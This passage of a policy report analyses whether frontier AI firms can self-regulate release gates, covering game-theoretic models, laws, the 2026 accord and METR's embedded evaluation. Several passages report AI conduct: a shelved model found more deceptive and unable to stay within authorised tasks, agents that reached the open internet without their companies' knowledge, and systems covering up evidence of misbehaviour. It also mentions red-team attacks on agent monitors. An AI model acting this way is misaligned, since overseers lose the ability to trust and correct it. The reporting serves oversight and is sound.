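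OpenAI's April 2025 clause works in the opposite direction. It allows the company to "adjust [its] requirements" after a rival releases a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

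Anthropic would take more precautions if its rivals did, and OpenAI might take fewer if its rivals took fewer. Neither clause requires any company to go first. If two companies each promise to gate deployment once they are confident that the other is doing so, they keep their promises whether both gate or both rush. An agreement could set a common start date, define what counts as gating, and appoint someone to confirm that the others have begun.

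OpenAI made a more generous promise in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The terms are so loose that OpenAI could always decide that no rival qualified.

### Whether a company can slow down alone

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies need no special help. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his September reply, made the day after Amodei called for pacing. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it. He told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval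 process that would supersede product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline them. He also thinks the fears are overblown, and said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Taken literally, Sacks's advice still has the two companies agreeing with each other. He mostly objects to what they want from the government. But his point about liability does challenge the first premise, and it fits into the worked example. Suppose a rushed release has an expected cost of L in lawsuits and lost customers. Rushing alone is then worth 5 − L, and rushing together is worth 1 − L. If L is more than 2, gating is better whatever the rival does, and no agreement is necessary.

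L is probably not that large for the worst harms. A company cannot pay damages beyond its assets, and Askell and colleagues add that some harms from AI are too diffuse to pin on one developer. Courts also act after the harm, which is too late if it is irreversible. Liability should work better for smaller, more traceable harms. The European Union will soon provide some evidence. Constantin notes that from 9 December it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability.

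The companies' actions give Sacks better support. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after one of its models breached Hugging Face and it found that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for hacking. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and that many other research workloads had to wait for a tougher security standard. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead, though his essay gives no figures.

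Labs can slow down alone to some extent, so Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* overstates the problem when it claims that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". OpenAI did slow down, though it did so straight after an embarrassing breach, when another incident would have been unusually damaging and it had unusually little to gain from rushing. The case for an agreement needs only a weaker premise, which still holds. Caution puts a company at some disadvantage if its competitors don't follow, so each company is less cautious than it would like the whole industry to be.

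Amodei goes further and argues that caution can benefit a company. He says some recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. If rivals lose good staff by being careless, the gain from rushing alone falls, perhaps far enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game. But his evidence is mainly his own experience of recruiting, and he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. The effect is likely to be strongest for practices that applicants can see and that cost little revenue, whereas a long product delay does cost revenue.

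### Whether the others would really accept a delay

The second premise has plenty of stated support. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the July statement on pacing had signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and according to Axios, OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording.

Statements like these are weak evidence because, in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm wants the other to gate and would praise gating whether or not it meant to gate itself. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative, such as OpenAI putting training on hold or Anthropic accepting embedded evaluators before any other firm had to.

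The symmetrical payoffs also leave out a conflict between leaders and followers. Delaying all companies equally preserves the leader's position, while a company in third place may see a rushed release as its best chance to catch up. If that company valued joint gating at less than 1 point, it would prefer an open race even with perfect enforcement. To get that company to join, a pact might need to treat companies differently, for instance by applying gates only to models above a set level of capability, which the leader would reach first.

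Investors may be harder to persuade to accept a delay than executives. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so even a delay shared by all the companies could be expensive for their shareholders.

### Companies outside the agreement

Sacks has made points on both sides of the third premise. In a September interview summarised in 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he called the frontier market a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, an agreement between those two companies would cover most of the frontier. But in July, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he had described how the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5, an openly released Chinese model, on their own data. Anyone can legally do the same, and a gate at Anthropic or OpenAI has no effect on a model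 whose weights are already public.

How much outside competition weakens a gate depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Suppose the best outsider is nine months behind and releases its models without a gate. If the members hold a model back for three months, defenders get three months to prepare, and the members keep six months of their lead. If they hold it back for twelve months, the outsider releases something equivalent after nine, so the last three months add no protection and the members fall behind. Outsiders therefore limit how long a gate can usefully last, but short gates can still be worth having. Amodei wants to maintain chip export controls while seeking coordination with China, and these aims are consistent, since controls that lengthen the lag leave more time for gates.

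How much developers outside the agreement matter also depends on the type of danger. A criminal who wants to hack hospitals may find a slightly older model from an outsider nearly as useful as a member's latest. Outsiders matter less, until they catch up, if the worry is that developers will lose control of the most capable system in existence, because that system probably belongs to a member.

An outsider is also a free rider. It benefits when the members reduce risk, without accepting the same limits, and it can catch up while they wait. The members know this, which gives each of them an excuse to leave. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, and Axios notes that China's open-weight models are closing the gap.

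President Trump took that view when he rejected the companies' call for a slowdown two days after they made it. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is a high value of e, or enmity, which means that a team counts a rival's success as a loss in itself. High enmity makes every team less careful. China pursues its own approach to governing AI. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought that significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents.

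Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Two governments that learn about each other's accidents may come to agree on what a gate should test for, although a hotline puts no condition on any release. Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments suggests that some Chinese developers will join an agreement with few requirements, but nobody has yet offered them a stricter one.

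### If one company gains a near-decisive lead

The repeated-game argument assumes there will be more rounds. But a company might gain a lead so large that its rivals could neither catch up nor retaliate, for example by being the first to automate its research. Askell and colleagues warn that even steady progress, if rapid enough, could make responsible development more like a one-shot game, in which developers have less incentive to cooperate.

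Suppose the earlier firm with a δ of 0.95 also faces a probability h, in each quarter, that somebody gains such a lead and the game ends. A point in the next round is then worth 0.95 × (1 − h) points today. If cheating takes three rounds to detect, the agreement breaks down once h is above about 16%, which is roughly a 50% chance that the race ends within a year. If firms detect cheating before the next round, the agreement survives until h reaches about 47%, which is more than a 90% chance that the race ends within a year. Faster detection would therefore keep an agreement going much further into a period of rapid progress.

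These figures are too favourable because they leave out the value of gaining the lead. A firm that rushes is more likely to gain it, so the value of rushing rises above 5 as the end of the race approaches. Fear might lower that value. A firm that expects to lose control of such a powerful system if it rushes will value rushing at much less than 5, perhaps less than 3. If the value is below 3, the firm would prefer to gate alongside a rival it trusts, even in a single round.

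The people involved do not share that fear equally. Sacks sees a panic, while Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" in a comment that Axios quotes. Askell and colleagues point out that such differences make cooperation harder, because a company that thinks the danger is small expects to gain more from rushing, which gives cautious companies less reason to trust it. An agreement has a better chance if the companies make it while they still expect many more rounds of competition.

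## The arguments from expertise, speed and a path to law

A law could also keep cautious companies from falling behind their competitors, and it would bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement. Supporters of self-regulation therefore have to explain why companies should set the gates themselves, at least at first. They argue that developers know best what to test, that companies can revise a code much faster than legislators can amend a statute, and that voluntary norms can later become law.

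### What developers know

Developers work with a model before anyone else sees it, and they know how they trained it. The FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, counted such "hands-on" experience among the advantages of self-regulation, though it was discussing industry codes in general.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers of AI would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most serious risks. He no longer thinks this is a reason to wait. He wants mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks.

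A company can know what to test and still lack a reason to run the test or publish a bad result. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. These groups are campaigning for a binding law, so they are hardly neutral, but a company that finds a problem does have to choose between disclosing it and keeping its launch date.

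Governments can also hire people who know how to test models, as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of learning about them. Outside testers have their limits too. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems, presumably including the developers' own.

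Developers' expertise is a good reason to have them help write the tests and supply much of the evidence, but not to let them decide whether a model has passed. Amodei himself draws a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, whose officials certify aircraft even though the manufacturers know far more about them.

### How quickly a code can change

Amodei points out that AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the leading AI companies' software in only four years. Congress can take that long to pass one law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By contrast, the companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. A company that discovers a new danger in a model can also add a test for it the same week.

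A company can drop a test as quickly as it can add one. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August. Some such changes are sensible, since useless rules should be dropped. But a company is most tempted to loosen a rule when it is about to delay a product, which is also when the rule matters most. If several companies made an agreement and every change needed the others' consent, the rules would be harder to loosen. They would also be harder to tighten, which would make the speed argument much weaker.

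Statutes need not be slow once Congress has passed them, because they can leave the details to an agency. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would let CAISI set and revise requirements for developers, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. But a statute can also be more rigid than any company's policy. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, which would leave only Congress able to make the rules stricter.

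### From company frameworks to statutes

Much of what companies wrote in their safety frameworks has since become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover matters already in the companies' own policies, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights. The law adds a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers.

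The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the same structure. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign but still has to comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

| Part of the gate | California's SB 53 | EU code, backed by the AI Act |
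|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Thresholds that the company writes | Risk tiers that the company writes and the Commission can question |
| Evidence | The company's assessments, summarised in public before release | A report to the Commission before release, with outside evaluation unless an exception applies |
| Decision-maker | The company | The company, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
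| Consequence of failure | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaches of the company's own framework | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose what to promise. A company may loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI also keeps its legal compliance document separate from its older framework, which presumably limits how much of that framework California could enforce. The European rules go further because an outside authority can overrule a company's release decision.

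New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei reasoned that lawmakers would learn from disclosure where the risks were and could then write more precise rules.

The frameworks probably made these laws easier to pass, since companies could hardly call a practice unworkable when they already followed it. The frameworks may also have lowered lawmakers' ambitions. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The governor vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, contains no such prohibition.

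### How a code can forestall a law

A technical director at the American home appliance makers' association once said that the only way for an industry to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this idea, using pollution as its example. In the model, firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government may impose further restraints. The firms then produce and sell under whatever restraints are in place.

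Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, so people may be as content with a weaker rule that firms adopt voluntarily as with a stricter law that requires a campaign. Firms can therefore offer just enough restraint to make a campaign not worthwhile.

In an invented example of how this works, each point of strictness in the release gates gives the public one point of benefit. If the companies do nothing, a campaign produces a law worth 8 points. If they have already adopted gates worth *v* points, a campaign starts from a higher base and ends with a total of 8 + *v*/6 points. Campaigning itself reduces the public's benefit by *c* points. People are therefore indifferent between campaigning and not campaigning when *v* = 8 + *v*/6 − *c*, which gives *v* = 1.2 × (8 − *c*).

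| Cost of a campaign | Gates needed to forestall it | What a campaign would gain the public, after costs, if companies did nothing | Likely choice by the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 7.5 | Accept the law, which at 8 points is weaker |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Adopt gates worth 6 |
| 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Adopt gates worth 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | Do nothing |

If a law is worth 8 points to the public and campaigning for it uses up 3, the companies can escape the law by adopting gates worth 6. The public is better off, because the campaign would have left it with only 5. But the gates become weaker as campaigning becomes harder, and if a campaign would use up all 8 points, the companies need not offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues also find that firms can forestall a law in more circumstances if they act together, since each firm acting alone would rather leave the restraint to the others. They see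 this as a reason to let an industry coordinate on such measures.

In their working paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) looked at factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which were unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases for each dollar of output, which fits the model if an organised membership makes campaigning easier. A federal law had also begun to require factories to report their releases, which made it easier to find out who was polluting. Nobody has comparable figures from before the reporting began, so its share of the fall is uncertain. If it did help, the state transparency laws on AI could strengthen companies' voluntary gates in the same way, by giving campaigners information they can use.

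The model's favourable result for the public depends on conditions that fit AI badly. It assumes that the firms' restraint is binding, for example because they have built it into their machinery, whereas an AI company can rewrite its policy after the campaign for regulation ends. It also assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. The public is better off only in comparison with a costly campaign. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, partly because consumers are numerous and tend to leave the work to each other. They also find that self-regulation can end up even further from the best level.

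A slightly weaker rule may be worth accepting to avoid a political fight over ordinary pollution, but it is much harder to accept if the missing 2 points would have prevented a catastrophe. A government hoping to negotiate a stricter agreement by threatening a law also loses leverage if the companies have already calmed the public.

Online privacy may be an example of the bad outcome. The Federal Trade Commission told Congress in 1998 that industry self-regulation might be enough. By May 2000 it had concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough without some legislation, but Congress passed no general online privacy law in the next two decades.

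### The accord and the bills of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the companies had reason to take the threat of federal law seriously. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Three days later, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed on social media by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. The companies signed the accord on 29 September. The model predicts this order of events, though the summer's incidents could explain both the bills and the accord.

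The accord's weakness also fits the model. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. This makes a campaign for a strict law expensive, so the companies could offer little, and the accord contains no release gate. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

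So far, however, the accord has not discouraged legislators from writing bills. One AI bill failed to advance in the Senate on the day of the signing, but the accord was only hours old and is unlikely to have been the reason. In early October Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles for legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

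| Bill | Who tests | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model meets government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

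The SAFE AI Act would apply its tests before internal deployment as well, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. It would be the first of these bills to turn pacing into law. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

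These bills are less friendly to the companies than the proposals that preceded the accord. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. If the companies hoped the accord would satisfy Congress, it has not done so yet, although none of the bills has passed.

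A weak statute might do more than any code to prevent a strong one. Hashim makes this charge against Anthropic's leaked draft, which would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer. This oversight would be much weaker than that of the aviation-style regulator in Amodei's essay. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

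The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favourably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One of these is probably what happens to state law. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he had argued that a federal framework must be a single statute that overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A voluntary accord cannot do this, so Londono wants Congress to legislate. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate in September also want Congress to legislate, but they want states to remain free to go further.

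## Whether promises are kept and how breaches can be found

An agreement on release gates reduces risk only if the companies keep it, and it will not last unless each company can find out when another has broken it. The leading companies have mostly published the documents they promised in 2023 and 2024, though sometimes late. Outsiders know much less about whether the companies ran their tests well or acted on the results.

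### What public documents show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the July 2023 commitments, which nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

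The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. The average for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-made content was 92.2%, but many companies earned those points simply because they had no audio or image models. The worst result was for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.)

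Two of the low-scoring items matter most for release gates. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing covered all the dangers named in the commitments. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, partly because they had built those teams' assessments into the model launch process. So no company showed both that it had tested for all the listed dangers and that its trust and safety team had a say in the launch.

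A company that scored zero on a commitment in this study may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores also don't show which actions companies took because of the commitments and which they would have taken anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other signatories, but the Forum cannot inspect companies, so the gap probably reflects which companies join it.

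The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the promised safety frameworks had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. A list METR first posted that month includes eight companies with published policies, all among the first 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit, so those three cannot be credited to the promise. The other five appeared around the time of the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. xAI's was only a draft, and the company then missed its own deadline for finishing it.

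The list may not be complete. Williams and Freund later counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. If that count is right, at least four of the first 16 signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline. One was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the company had no published framework, more than two years after it signed.

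The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes its index twice a year. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
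| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not consistently get better grades than those that didn't. Z.ai, which signed, did no better than Alibaba, which had promised nothing, and Mistral, another signatory, did worse. The index also found that some companies with frameworks lack parts of a gate. xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

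Some caution about the grades is warranted. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The indicators also include whether a company took part in the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the Institute organised. These two measure a company's cooperation with the Institute more than whether it kept its promises.

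Checks like these are also slow. Wang and colleagues published their scores two years after the first companies signed. In the earlier example of two firms that each release a model every quarter, a breach that stays hidden that long, or eight rounds, benefits the firm that commits it unless δ, the value today of a point that arrives one round later, is at least about 0.92. A half-yearly index that caught every breach would lower this threshold to about 0.71. With ordinary impatience, δ is roughly 0.95, so even the slow check might deter breaches in calm times. But a 4% chance each quarter that one firm wins the race outright would push δ below 0.92, and the check would then be too slow.

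### A late report and a shelved model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised the White House such reports for significant new models. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. It published a short document in April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it had kept them.

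Much of this dispute is about what "release" means. Anyone could use the model in March, so the public was exposed to any risks it carried, but Google could still argue that the duty to report had not yet begun. An agreement that attaches conditions to "release" or "deployment" without defining the term would allow the same argument. Defining the term by who can use the model would prevent this.

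The best example of a company holding a model back is OpenAI, which halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the White House signing. It had planned to release the model in October 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

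This gate led OpenAI to give up a planned product in the middle of a race, though the delay was short, as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the successor scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 was meant to improve on. The gate therefore seems to have done more to keep alignment from getting worse than to improve it, which is still useful when capabilities are rising.

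Both cases may be a poor basis for a general rule. A missing report is easy to notice, but outsiders may never hear about a company that gets a bad test result and releases the model anyway. A company that cancels a launch, by contrast, has good reason to explain why. The public record could therefore make companies appear to neglect reports but act on bad test results, even if the reverse were true.

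### Incident reports and outside reviews

Somebody has to see inside the company to find a breach of the more important kind. The easiest source is the company's own incident reports, which California's SB 53 now requires in serious cases, but a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that since late August a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two. In some of them, OpenAI's agents had reached or posted to the open internet without the company's knowledge. Such cases may become harder to detect. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as carefully as critical security systems.

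Outside reviewers can test whether a company would notice problems. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found a number of new vulnerabilities in a three-week exercise at OpenAI. An auditor who only read the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably have missed these weaknesses. The exercises are a good model for the audits that the White House accord requires.

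Reviewers can also disagree with a company's reasoning. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and its framing, among other problems. Counting published documents would not have revealed these problems with the evidence.

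Most reviews before a release have been shallower than this. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few of its own tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR disclosed these terms and took no payment, but readers could not know what the first draft had contained.

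Voluntary reviews also leave out companies that would rather not take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but the terms allowed a participant to leave silently. That is a sensible way to attract companies to a research project, but it would be useless for enforcing an agreement, because the company with the most to hide would leave and nobody would know.

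### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve several of these problems, since they do not depend on the company to select the evidence. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

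The arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

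METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models, and it decides what falls into them. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the Mythos 5.1 review, because Anthropic cannot rewrite METR's conclusions.

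The first important results came three weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The parties to a shared gate would need to know whether a model had crossed a threshold, and here an outsider with good access publicly questioned the company's answer. METR had no power to act on its doubt, so Anthropic still decided how to respond.

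In a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

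Some of this secrecy is useful, because a company that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to hurry. But a promise about pace would limit the rate at which AI speeds up research, and that rate is a trade secret, so rivals would have to take METR's word for it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent, is understaffed, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

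METR's record partly addresses this concern. In May it criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and in November it questioned the company's reading of a threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. It also has other funding, with commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August. Accenture may be in a more awkward position, because it makes money by helping businesses deploy AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator can also be reluctant to offend a business partner.

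The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. The attention this would attract gives METR some protection, though Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February despite the attention that drew. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, and Amodei wants a law to require them. Either would be a partial admission that Gyges is right about voluntary arrangements.

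Deep access creates a security risk, because every evaluator is another organisation from which someone could steal secrets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and they later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. If six companies each give several evaluators deep access, the evaluators' security will matter almost as much as the companies' own.

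### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even evaluators who work inside a company's offices depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

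The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the two accounts do not fully contradict each other, because a researcher can break a real confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. An agreement therefore depends on who decides what staff may disclose, and when. OpenAI decided after the conversations had taken place, on evidence the public has not seen. Anthropic's terms with METR let staff speak freely, and the company removes sensitive material later, before publication. That seems the better design, although no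 public dispute has tested it yet.

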